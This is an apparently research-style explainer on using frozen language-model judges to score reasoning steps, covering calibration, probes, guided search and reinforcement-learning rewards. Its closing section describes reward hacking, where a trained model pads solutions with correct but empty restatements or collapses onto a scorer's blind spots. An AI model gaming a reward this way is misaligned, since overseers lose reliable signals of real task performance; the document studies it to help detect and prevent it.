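If a judge reasons about a step and concludes, "So the division is wrong," the next word is almost certain to be "No". The probability of that word then measures how closely the verdict follows from the reasoning instead of how doubtful the step is.

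The doubt hasn't disappeared. If $r$ stands for a piece of reasoning that the judge might write, the overall chance that it ends with "Yes" is

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid r)$$

For almost every $r$, the last factor is close to 0 or 1, so the uncertainty is in $P(r)$, the chance that the judge writes that reasoning. If 70% of the judge's possible critiques approve a step, a single critique will give a score near 1 seven times out of ten and near 0 otherwise, but hardly ever 0.7.

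The remedy, which Khalifa and colleagues use with their trained judges, is to sample several critiques and average their scores. After each critique, their program adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They report that single scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. When a trained 1.5B judge guided a search on MATH problems, averaging four critiques instead of using one raised accuracy by more than five points.

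An average over a few critiques is still rough. With eight critiques and a true approval rate of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/8}$, or 0.16. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time. If 30% of its critiques approve a wrong step, a majority of five will approve it only 16% of the time, but if 70% approve it, that rises to 84%.

### Why VERDI's figures look so bad

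The judges in VERDI show an extreme form of the problem. GPT-4.1-mini gave practically every verdict a probability above 0.999. Qi and colleagues measured how well that probability separated right verdicts from wrong ones, and found an AUROC of 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511 on their three public datasets, where 0.5 is chance. For three Qwen3.5 models on two of the datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.325 to 0.494, so these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

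Compressed probabilities alone wouldn't cause this, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The small differences that remained didn't indicate which verdicts were right.

This is consistent with the AUROC of 0.940 for the frozen 27B judge, which measures how well yes/no scores separate right steps from wrong ones. Qi and colleagues instead measure how well a judge's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones, and always gives its verdict a probability of 0.999. Its confidence is the same whether its verdict is correct or not, so its AUROC by Qi and colleagues' measure is 0.5. But its yes/no score is 0.999 for 90% of right steps and 0.001 for 90% of wrong ones, so its AUROC for separating right steps from wrong ones is 0.90.

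The set-ups differed in other ways too:

| | Frozen 27B judge on ProcessBench | Qwen3.5-27B in VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Steps in mathematical solutions | Summaries and factual claims |
| What the AUROC compares | Right and wrong steps | Right and wrong verdicts |
| Text before the verdict | None | A written analysis |
| Token behind the score | An option letter | "yes" or "no" in a structured reply |
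| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.325 and 0.479 |

The shortened prompt in VERDI's appendix names the verdict field before the analysis field. If the judge filled them in that order, it gave its verdict before writing the analysis, so the structured format is more likely than the analysis to have saturated the probabilities.

The effect also isn't universal. On seven checks from Qi and colleagues' production system, the verdict probabilities of GPT-4.1-mini had AUROCs between 0.602 and 0.995. Anyone using such a probability should therefore test it on their own task first.

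Their own method looks for signs of doubt in the written analysis. One sign is the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict. If a judge finds support for only two claims out of three but still answers "yes" to the whole, the verdict may be wrong. A small statistical model, fitted on labelled verdicts, combines this share with six other features. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini on the public datasets and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 models. It can't detect an argument that is consistent but wrong, and on one dataset, 59% of the errors had analyses that mostly or entirely agreed with the verdict.

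### Confidence in the answer, and the likelihood of the text

A program can also score a solution without asking the judge a question, because a language model gives a probability to every token in a text it processes. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CRew, which uses the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. If the judge has processed the working correctly, it should give a higher probability to the answer the working leads to than to a different one.

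CRew was tested on RewardMATH, where each problem comes with one right and nine wrong solutions by various models. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right solution the highest score.

| Signal | Right solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Average probability of the final answer | 27.1% |
| Direct yes/no score | 16.6% |
| Number written by the judge | 13.3% |
| Likelihood of the whole solution | 2.1% |
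| Random choice | 10.0% |

Confidence in the answer was clearly better than the direct yes/no score. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge, it reached 40.2%, compared with 37.3% for the best trained scorer in the comparison. But Du and colleagues had little incentive to find the best yes/no prompt, and they report the yes/no score only for the 7B model, so it is unclear how much of confidence's lead over the yes/no score would remain with a stronger judge.

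The method works only for problems with a short, definite answer, and it scores the whole solution, so it can't locate an error. It can also miss errors. If a solution contains "96 / 16 = 8" followed by "The answer is 8", the second 8 repeats the first, so a judge may assign it a high probability even though the division is wrong.

One way to get step scores from answer probabilities is to measure how they change after each step, the approach of *STEP* (2026). In its simplest form, the signal for step $t$ is

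$$\Delta_t = P(a \mid x, y_{1:t}) - P(a \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{1:t}$ are the steps so far and $a$ is an answer. If the probability of "6 cookies" rises from 0.55 to 0.90 after the division step, the signal is +0.35. This measures progress and not correctness. A true remark that leads nowhere gets about zero, and a wrong step that makes the model sure of a wrong answer gets a high value if $a$ is that answer. In this form, the signal is hard to interpret unless the right answer is known.

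The likelihood of the step's own text is another candidate. For a step of $n$ tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is usually an average of log probabilities:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

Scoring a step by its likelihood rewards text that is easy to predict. A standard but wrong step can get a higher likelihood than a valid but unusual one. On RewardMATH, the likelihood of the whole solution did much worse than chance, so it favoured wrong solutions.

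The probability a solver assigns to its own steps isn't much better. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve problems in mathematics, planning and general knowledge, and measured how well various signals identified its wrong steps. Random scores averaged an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.278. The average log probability of a step's tokens got 0.291, and the probability of the whole step got 0.326. Sampling other versions of each step and measuring how much their meanings differed got 0.324, and took far more computation.

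*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) takes the likelihood from a larger model than the one that wrote the step. This removes one weakness, because the larger model may assign low likelihood to mistakes that are likely under a small solver. The score still favors conventional text.

### Reading the model's internal activations

For every token, a model computes thousands of internal numbers called activations, and the "Yes" and "No" logits are a narrow summary of them. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise wrong steps directly from the activations, while the language model stays frozen.

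Ni and colleagues built a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters. It takes the solver's activations from every layer for each token of a step, processes them with a small transformer, averages over the tokens and outputs one probability for the step. The solver already computes these activations as it writes, so a separate judge isn't needed. They report that the probe was 2.6 to 25 times as fast as a PRM.

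They trained the probe on about 32,000 solutions by the same solver. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the solver itself labelled the steps. The paper describes the version that uses the solver's labels as self-supervised and independent of verifiable final answers, but the labelling prompt includes the correct answer. So in practice, training the probe requires problems with known answers but no human step labels.

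Their tests also included P(True). An earlier version of the paper, by Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, credits this baseline to Kadavath and colleagues, which makes it a close relative of the yes/no score. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve for wrong steps, where higher is better:

| Signal | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge | All |
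|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Best probe | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

P(True) was barely better than guessing, and using it made almost no difference in mathematics. Although the probe was trained only on math problems, it did about as well as the PRM in mathematics and better in other areas.

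The PRM in the table is the trained 7B scorer that had an AUROC of 0.954 on ProcessBench. If scores followed the bell curves used earlier, that AUROC would correspond to an area of about 0.84 on the MATH problems in this test, where 17.3% of the steps are wrong. The PRM got 0.531. So these steps were much harder to judge than those in ProcessBench, or their labels were noisier. The labels came from DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with human annotators on about 90% to 95% of steps.

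That can't fully explain why P(True) failed, since the PRM still did far better on the same steps. P(True) was also at a disadvantage because Qwen3-8B was judging its own work. An unsuitable prompt format could have hurt it too, as it may have in Liu and colleagues' tests of self-evaluation.

The probe doesn't beat the 7B PRM for every solver. With Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, the probe got 0.585 and the PRM got 0.613. A probe works only for the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new solver needs a new probe. The paper gives two figures for the cost of the labels, $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another. Training took four GPU-hours. Combining a probe with a PRM worked better than using either alone. On the MATH problems, adding a probe's score to that of another 7B PRM raised the area from 0.586 to 0.613.

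A trained readout applies a similar idea to a separate judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same 27B model for their readout and their direct yes/no score. The readout reached 77.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 68.2 for the direct score, which suggests that the model can detect more errors than its answer tokens show. That lead is about as large as the typical gain from critiquing each step separately instead of critiquing the whole solution once, but the readout adds almost no computation to each judgement.

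### Training a scorer on the judge's own probabilities

Probes and readouts need labels. Gadetsky and colleagues train a new PRM without labels, using the frozen judge's probabilities as the training signal. A PRM trained to copy the judge's step scores would also copy its mistakes, so they first look for a better way to use the judge's probabilities.

Their method scores a whole batch of solutions together. The program puts $N$ solutions into one long sequence and marks each with a proposed first error: plus signs up to that point, then a minus sign. The joint score of the proposed positions $j_1$ to $j_N$ is

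$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\ln p^-_{n,j_n} + \sum_{t<j_n}\ln p^+_{n,t}\Big)$$

Here $p^+_{n,t}$ and $p^-_{n,t}$ are the rescaled probabilities of the two signs after step $t$ of solution $n$. If a solution has no proposed error, the first term drops out. The formula resembles the one for a single solution, but each probability now also depends on the earlier solutions and signs in the sequence. If the signs on the first few solutions are right, they help the judge recognize errors in later ones.

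Thirteen solutions of six steps each have $7^{13}$ possible labellings, or about 97 billion, which is too many to try. The researchers therefore train a PRM to propose good ones. It starts from the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model, with a small number of added weights and a new output layer, and assigns a probability to each possible position of the first error in a solution. The program samples positions for a batch of solutions, gets their joint score from the frozen judge, and adjusts the PRM to make high-scoring positions more likely. An extra term rewards the PRM for spreading out its probabilities, so that it doesn't settle on one pattern too early.

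After training, the PRM reads each solution separately, in one pass. Its first-error F1 on ProcessBench was well above that of the frozen judge it had learned from:

| Set | Frozen judge | PRM trained on its joint scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 8.5 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 9.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 13.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 13.2 |

Gadetsky and colleagues credit the gains to joint scoring, since the PRM and the frozen judge share a base model and prompt template. But the frozen judge's uncorrected scores may all have been too low, so part of the gain could come from better-scaled scores rather than better recognition of errors.

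Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM trained with human labels on the same data. The PRM's average F1 of about 48 is below the 52.2 that the same 14B model got by writing critiques, and below the 56.2 of a smaller, mathematics-specialised model trained on PRM800K's human labels. For a few thousand solutions, having the frozen model write critiques is simpler and probably more accurate. Training makes more sense for someone with no labels and millions of steps to score, because writing a critique of every solution would soon take more GPU time than the training.

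## Does the score help when it steers search or training?

The score can help, but by less than the early results suggested. In 2023, step scores from frozen judges improved searches for solutions to word problems. But a majority vote over complete solutions sometimes did as well with much less computation, and in a later test with two 7B models, random numbers worked almost as well as the score. In a 2026 experiment, training with a frozen judge's probabilities improved a small model, but that judge scored final answers, not steps. The closest tests of step rewards used trained scorers, and the model learned to exploit some of them.

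### How a step score guides a beam search

A beam search builds several solutions in parallel, one step at a time. After each step, the program keeps the most promising partial solutions and drops the rest. In the main experiments of *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, the program keeps five partial solutions and has the model write 16 possible next steps for each, so 80 candidates compete for five places. The same model judges every new step. The program then ranks the candidates by

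$$\mathcal{E}(y_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})^{\lambda}\, s_t^{\,1-\lambda}$$

Here $P$ is the likelihood of step $y_t$ given the problem $x$ and the earlier steps, $s_t$ is the judge's score for that step, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 (only the score counts) and 1 (only the likelihood counts). The researchers used $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout.

Suppose one candidate step has a likelihood of 0.30 and a score of 0.50, and another has a likelihood of 0.12 and a score of 0.95. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the first candidate ranks higher, by 0.39 to 0.34, despite its much lower score. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the second ranks higher, by 0.57 to 0.44.

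The weight matters less if the judge gives nearly every step a score close to 1. Two steps scored 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 1% in the formula, so almost any difference in their likelihoods outweighs the difference in their scores. The judge then has little influence on this kind of search, even if it ranks the steps well.

The program can also pick the five survivors at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\mathcal{E}/\tau}$. When the temperature $\tau$ is close to zero, it keeps the top five. A higher temperature usually makes a single solution worse but produces more varied solutions, which helps if the program chooses the final answer by vote.

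### What the 2023 beam search achieved

The best-known result comes from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs, with each line as a step. A computer ran the finished program, so the judge only had to check whether each line calculated the right thing, not the arithmetic itself.

| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Tokens per problem |
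|---|---|---|
| One program, no search | 72.0% | 300 |
| One program from guided search | 80.2% | 27,700 |
| Majority vote, no search | 80.4% | 7,400 |
| Guided search with a majority vote | 85.5% | 550,000 |

Guided search gained 8.2 points over a single program, but a majority vote matched it with about a quarter of the tokens. The search reached 85.5% only when it also used voting, which took 74 times as many tokens as the plain vote.

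The judge also doesn't deserve credit for the whole 8.2 points. Guiding the search by likelihood alone gave 77.1%, and guiding it by the judge's score alone gave 74.5%. Most of the gain was therefore available without asking the judge anything, and adding its score to the likelihood contributed the last 3.1 points. (In describing this test, the paper swaps the meaning of $\lambda$, but it states which quantity each figure belongs to.)

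A fairer comparison gives both methods about the same number of tokens. The researchers did this with Llama-2 13B, sampling only two next steps per partial solution instead of 16:

| Dataset | Type of problem | Majority vote | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems | 41.8% | 46.1% |
| AQuA | Algebra | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| SVAMP | Word problems | 71.2% | 74.6% |
| ASDiv | Word problems | 66.2% | 67.7% |
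| TabMWP | Problems with tables | 43.7% | 49.6% |
| StrategyQA | Commonsense | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 74.4% | 74.0% |

Guided search beat the vote on all five mathematical datasets and used no more tokens on any of them. It was slightly behind on the two commonsense datasets. A deficit of 0.4 points could easily be chance, but guided search clearly had no benefit there.

The researchers attribute this partly to the length of the solutions. Commonsense answers take only a few steps, so a search has few chances to stop an early mistake from spreading. The results with Codex fit that explanation. On GSM8K, the gain from guided search rose from 5.5 points for the shortest solutions to 9.8 for the longest. On StrategyQA, it was less than half a point for solutions with fewer than five steps and 3.4 points for longer ones.

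Right and wrong solutions also had clearly different scores in arithmetic but almost the same scores on the commonsense questions of StrategyQA, where most low-scoring solutions still reached the right answer. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a solution with a false step will often be right by luck. The scores could therefore be accurate for individual steps and still be of little use for picking answers.

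Some of the judge's errors had little to do with logic. It gave low scores to a correct program with awkward variable names and tended to mark down steps with hedges such as "it seems". A search guided by such a judge will favour confident, tidy text.

### Tree search and what the score adds

A beam search can't go back to a partial solution it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it keeps all of them in a tree and works in rounds. In each round, the program moves down the tree to a promising partial solution and has the model write several possible next steps. It follows the one with the highest reward, repeats this until it reaches an answer, and then updates the value of every step on the path. To decide which existing branch to follow, it picks the one with the highest

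$$Q + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the branch's estimated value, $N$ is the number of earlier visits to the point where the branches divide, $n$ is the number of visits to this branch, and $w$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has neglected.

For example, take $w = 1$ and a point with ten earlier visits. One branch has a value of 0.7 after six visits, and another has a value of 0.6 after two. With the bonus added, their totals are 1.32 and 1.67, so the search follows the branch with the lower value. In a short search, the bonus often outweighs the judge's scores in this choice. The scores matter more when the program chooses which new step to follow and, at the end, which complete solution to return.

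RAP, the search method in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), combines several rewards. Its developers tested them separately, which shows what self-evaluation contributed. One test used LLaMA-33B on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model plans how to restack coloured blocks.

| Rewards that guided the search | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Self-evaluation | 14% |
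| Progress towards the goal | 21% |
| Likelihood of the move | 46% |
| Likelihood and progress | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

Self-evaluation was better than no reward but the weakest of the three, and adding it to the other two improved the result by only three points. The developers say this is because judging a move requires thinking several moves ahead, which a single yes/no answer doesn't allow. Likelihood works well here because the moves are short and follow a fixed pattern, so differences in wording don't distort it.

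On GSM8K, each step is a sub-question with its answer. The basic reward was agreement, meaning how often the model gave the same answer when it answered the sub-question several times. The developers then added one other reward at a time, using the first 300 problems:

| Rewards | One round | Ten rounds | Ten rounds, with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 35.0% | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| Agreement and likelihood | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
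| Agreement and self-evaluation | 41.0% | 45.0% | 50.3% |

With one round, self-evaluation helped the search solve 18 more problems, a gain of 6 points. With ten rounds, it helped solve one more, and with a vote over the ten rounds, four more. A plausible reason is that the score mainly helps the search try good steps first. After ten rounds, the search has tried many of the alternatives anyway and has used the agreement reward to identify which ones work.

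These figures are weak evidence about a correctness score, because RAP's Yes-or-No question on GSM8K was whether the new sub-question was useful. The model can answer a useful sub-question incorrectly, and RAP used the agreement reward to detect such errors.

RAP relied on self-evaluation alone for PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which each step applies a rule to a fact. The judge's prompt contained labelled examples of good and bad steps. The search produced a fully correct proof for 78.8% of the puzzles, compared with 64.8% for a single attempt. There was no run with a different reward or no reward, so it is unclear how much of this large gain came from the score and how much from making 20 rounds of attempts.

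### Replacing the score with random numbers

To test directly whether a score contributes anything, one can replace it with noise. In *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran RAP with two 7B models and replaced first the usefulness score and then the agreement reward with random numbers between 0 and 1. MultiArith is a set of easy arithmetic problems.

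| Model and dataset | Original RAP | Random usefulness score | Random agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 24.3% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 56.3% | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MultiArith | 57.2% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MultiArith | 91.1% | 90.6% | 81.1% |

They conclude that these models evaluate themselves almost at random. The Mistral results are good evidence for this. Mistral lost less than one point on either dataset when its usefulness scores were random. It lost 6.6 and 10 points when agreement was random, so the search did respond to a reward that carried information.

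The LLaMA2 results are less clear. On GSM8K, neither replacement made much difference, so we can't tell from that row which reward was informative. On MultiArith, using a random usefulness score lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. All the MultiArith percentages fit a test of 180 problems, so the drop would be eight problems. That could be chance, or the usefulness score could make a small real contribution.

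The result is compatible with RAP's own tests, where the benefit of self-evaluation had almost vanished after ten rounds. It also has the same limitation, since the question was "Is the new question useful?" rather than one about whether a step was correct. Both models were also smaller than the 33B model in the original work.

A second experiment is closer to a test of self-evaluation in general. Qi and colleagues deliberately left self-evaluation out of their search method, rStar, which values a step by how often solutions containing it end in an answer that most samples agree on. They then added self-evaluation of each step and ran the search with two 8B models from the Llama 3 family on GSM8K and StrategyQA, with two ways of choosing the final answer. Accuracy dropped in all eight comparisons, by between 0.4 and 4.1 points. The experiment was meant to justify their own reward, so they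 had no incentive to look for a good judging prompt, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all eight comparisons.

In Qi and colleagues' main results on GSM8K, RAP beat a majority vote over 64 solutions by 3.6 points with LLaMA2-7B and 3.4 with Mistral-7B, but lost by 2.7 to 6.4 points with three stronger models. On 500 problems from MATH, RAP with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct got 18.8%, while a vote over only eight solutions got 30.0%. These results compare whole methods, so the score may not be why RAP lost. Qi and colleagues suspect that RAP explores too narrowly because it can only propose another sub-question.

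### Problems with images

VReST, the 2025 tree search whose reward combines usefulness and correctness, has better results. Zhang and colleagues ran it with Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks of questions about diagrams and charts:

| Method | MathVista | MATH-Vision | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 54.6% | 14.5% | 27.3% |
| Ten solutions, highest reward wins | 57.7% | 19.1% | 31.8% |
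| Ten solutions, majority vote | 62.3% | 21.7% | 30.9% |
| Tree search, path with the highest average reward | 64.5% | 26.6% | 33.1% |
| Tree search with a majority vote | 65.4% | 28.3% | 38.1% |

Comparing the second and third rows best isolates the effect of the reward, since both start from ten complete solutions. Choosing by reward was better than writing one solution, so the yes/no probabilities carry some information. But taking a vote was better than choosing by reward on two of the three benchmarks, and the reward led by less than a point on the third.

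Tree search beat the plain vote everywhere but took about seven times as long, so a vote over seventy solutions would have been the natural comparison. To test the step scores, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that scored only the last step of each solution and gave all earlier steps a fixed value of 0.5. They report a significant drop in accuracy, so scoring intermediate steps helped within this search. Leaving out either the usefulness question or the correctness question also lowered accuracy.

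The MATH-Vision figures are the least certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 304 problems, so the basic tree search beat the vote by about 15 problems. The researchers also warn that errors in the model's judgement can spread through the search, because the same model proposes the steps, answers the sub-questions and scores the results.

### How accurate must the judge be?

A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose the solver proposes two candidates for each step, each right with probability $p$, and the program keeps the one with the higher score. If both are right or both are wrong, the judge makes no difference. If only one is right, the judge picks it with probability $A$. The chance of keeping a right step is then

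$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A = p + p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

The last term is the gain from judging. It is zero when $A$ is 0.5 and small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, because the two candidates are then usually both wrong or both right. This is consistent with the results on the easiest tasks in the beam search study. On one counting task, Codex scored 96.7% without search and 96.8% with it.

For a solver that gets 90% of its steps right, the gain adds up over an eight-step solution:

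| Chance that the judge picks the right candidate | Chance that a kept step is right | Chance that all eight steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.900 | 43% |
| 0.55 | 0.909 | 47% |
| 0.70 | 0.936 | 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.954 | 69% |
| 0.94 | 0.979 | 85% |

Suppose the solver writes two complete solutions instead. The chance that at least one is right throughout is $1 - 0.57^2$, or 68%, so even a perfect judge of whole solutions couldn't do better. Step-by-step search does about as well when $A$ is 0.8, and better when $A$ is higher. When $A$ is 0.7, it does worse than the perfect judge but might still do better than a realistic one.

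The calculation overestimates the benefit of search in one respect, because it assumes that the two candidates are independent when they come from the same model. If the model misinterprets the problem, both candidates will probably contain the same mistake, and the judge will have no correct step to select.

Reported AUROC figures can't substitute for $A$ because they pool steps from many problems, while a search compares alternatives for the same step. A practical check is to sample a few alternatives for each of about a hundred steps, label them, and count how often the judge scores the right one highest.

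A scorer that is better at finding errors isn't necessarily better at choosing answers, either. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten trained scorers, including one they had trained on a frozen judge's probabilities, each choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy over three benchmarks, although at least one solution was right for 69.1% of the problems. Their own scorer got 60.1% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B got 60.6%, even though the two scorers' first-error F1 on ProcessBench differed by about 25 points.

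They also used their 14B scorer to guide a tree search, which ran several separate beam searches to keep the solutions varied. With up to 256 solutions per problem, this beat a majority vote by 6.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With larger solvers, the benefit shrank and the tree search began to do harm. So guidance seems to help most when the solver is much weaker than the scorer. None of the frozen judges in the search studies was stronger than its solver, because each one scored its own output.

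### Training on a frozen judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and the training program makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Agnihotri and Kapoor used GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, with eight solutions per problem. In their version, the training signal for solution $i$ is its advantage,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

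where $r_i$ is its reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on problems from MATH and changed only the reward between runs. One reward came from the frozen 27B judge, after averaging over both option orders and a correction fitted on labelled answers. Another came from the company's trained readout. They tested the results on MATH500, a set of 500 other MATH problems:

| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain |
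|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 72.8% | 0.65 |
| Frozen judge | 75.5% | 3.35 |
| Trained readout | 76.8% | 4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 |

The random reward is an important control because earlier research found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with meaningless rewards. Here the random reward barely improved them, so the frozen judge's 3.35-point gain came mostly from the information its scores carried about the answers. The gain was about 70% of that from the answer key, even though the judge used no reference answers.

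The judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, so this is not evidence about step scores. Each reward also had only one training run. Testing the same checkpoint twice gave 74.9% and 73.9%, so the 1.3-point difference between the frozen judge and the readout could be noise. On 60 problems from AIME, a hard competition, the frozen judge's gain was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from no gain. The judge had about 16 times as many parameters as the model being trained, so the experiment can't show whether a model could improve by judging its own answers.

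The judge's poor calibration did little damage because the program calculates each advantage by subtracting the mean of the eight rewards. The judge's scores were too low on average throughout training, but an error that lowers all eight rewards equally cancels in the subtraction. Suppose two right solutions get 0.8 and six wrong ones get 0.1. The mean is 0.275, so the advantages are 0.525 and −0.175. If the judge scored every solution 0.1 lower, the advantages would be the same. An answer key would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, which have the same signs but larger magnitudes.

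Ranking within a group matters more. When only one of the eight solutions was correct, the frozen judge gave it the highest score 52.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. But in 57% of the groups, the solutions were all correct or all wrong. Scoring with an answer key gives every solution in such a group an advantage of zero. The judge still gives slightly different scores to equally correct answers, and these differences affect training even though they may be meaningless.

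### Rewards for partly correct solutions

Step scores could be most useful when every solution in a group is wrong, because an answer key then teaches the model nothing. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed in all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems. To give partial credit on such problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor asked which step contained the first error and calculated the share of the solution that came before it:

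$$\text{progress} = q_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

Here $q_0$ is the probability of no error, $q_k$ is the probability that the first error is at step $k$, and $n$ is the number of steps. A ten-step solution whose first error is certainly at step 7 has a progress of 0.6.

Step credit in training was tested only with the trained readout. The model trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. It reached 75.3% on MATH500 when rewarded using the answer key alone, and 75.7% when failed solutions also got half their progress as a reward. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 2.1 points, so the benefit of step credit is unproven even with a better scorer than the frozen judge. Replacing the answer key with the readout's probabilities and step credit gave 74.1%.

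A training step took about four minutes with the answer key alone, about eight with added step credit, and about 13.5 when the readout was run on both questions for every solution.

### How a model can exploit a step score

A reward only approximates what the designer wants, and optimisation finds the cases where the two differ. This happens in search as well as in training. Suppose a judge mistakenly scores 5% of wrong steps above 0.9. If the solver proposes 16 wrong steps, the chance that at least one scores that high is 56%, and with 80 it is 98%. The search then picks a wrong step because of its mistaken score. More candidates can therefore make a search worse when right steps are rare.

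Training goes further, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. This is called reward hacking. A correctness score is especially open to it, since a step can be correct without contributing anything. Take Ought's four-step cookie solution again, and suppose that a sentence restating part of the problem scores 0.95:

| Solution | Sum of scores | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
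| The four original steps | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| The same steps plus six restatements | 8.37 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Six restatements and no answer | 5.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Padding a solution raises the reward if the reward is the sum or the mean of the correctness scores, but not if it is the product or the minimum. All four rules score the solution that never attempts the problem higher than the original one. No way of combining correctness scores can fix this, because every sentence in that solution is correct. The reward has to include something else, such as a check of the final answer.

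Gadetsky and colleagues found that such training can fail quickly. They used a reward close to the minimum step score, which earlier researchers had introduced to delay reward hacking. They compared two scorers that differed only in their training labels: one learned from a frozen judge's probabilities and the other from human step labels. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks after training with each scorer's reward.

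| Model in training | Answer check | Scorer from human labels | Scorer from a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%, before collapse | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed early | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed early | 48.6%, before collapse |

With the scorer based on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after several hundred. With the scorer based on the frozen judge, both Math models finished training without any sign of reward hacking, but Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited that scorer too. The figures marked "before collapse" slightly overstate the method's performance, because they come from the last checkpoint before the collapse, and someone has to notice the collapse to choose that checkpoint.

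The usual remedy is to mix in some real answer checks. Gadetsky and colleagues added them for 10% of the training data. With the scorer trained on human labels, this produced a usable Qwen2.5-7B, though the model's training still broke down later. The same approach didn't produce a usable Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Surprisingly, the scorer without human labels was harder to exploit, and the researchers haven't fully explained why. Both scorers have the same base model and training solutions, so size and subject matter can't be the reason. The result also doesn't show that a frozen judge's own step scores would be safe to use as a reward, since that scorer had been trained considerably and no longer gave the same scores as the judge.

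Agnihotri and Kapoor found no growing gap between the frozen judge's scores and the true accuracy of final answers. But their training lasted only 100 steps, and one of the collapses above appeared only after several hundred iterations. They could check for a gap because they recorded whether each training answer matched the key, even in runs where the key did not affect the reward. Anyone who trains on a judge's scores can do the same with a small set of problems that have known answers. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy on those problems stays flat or falls, the model has probably started to exploit the judge.
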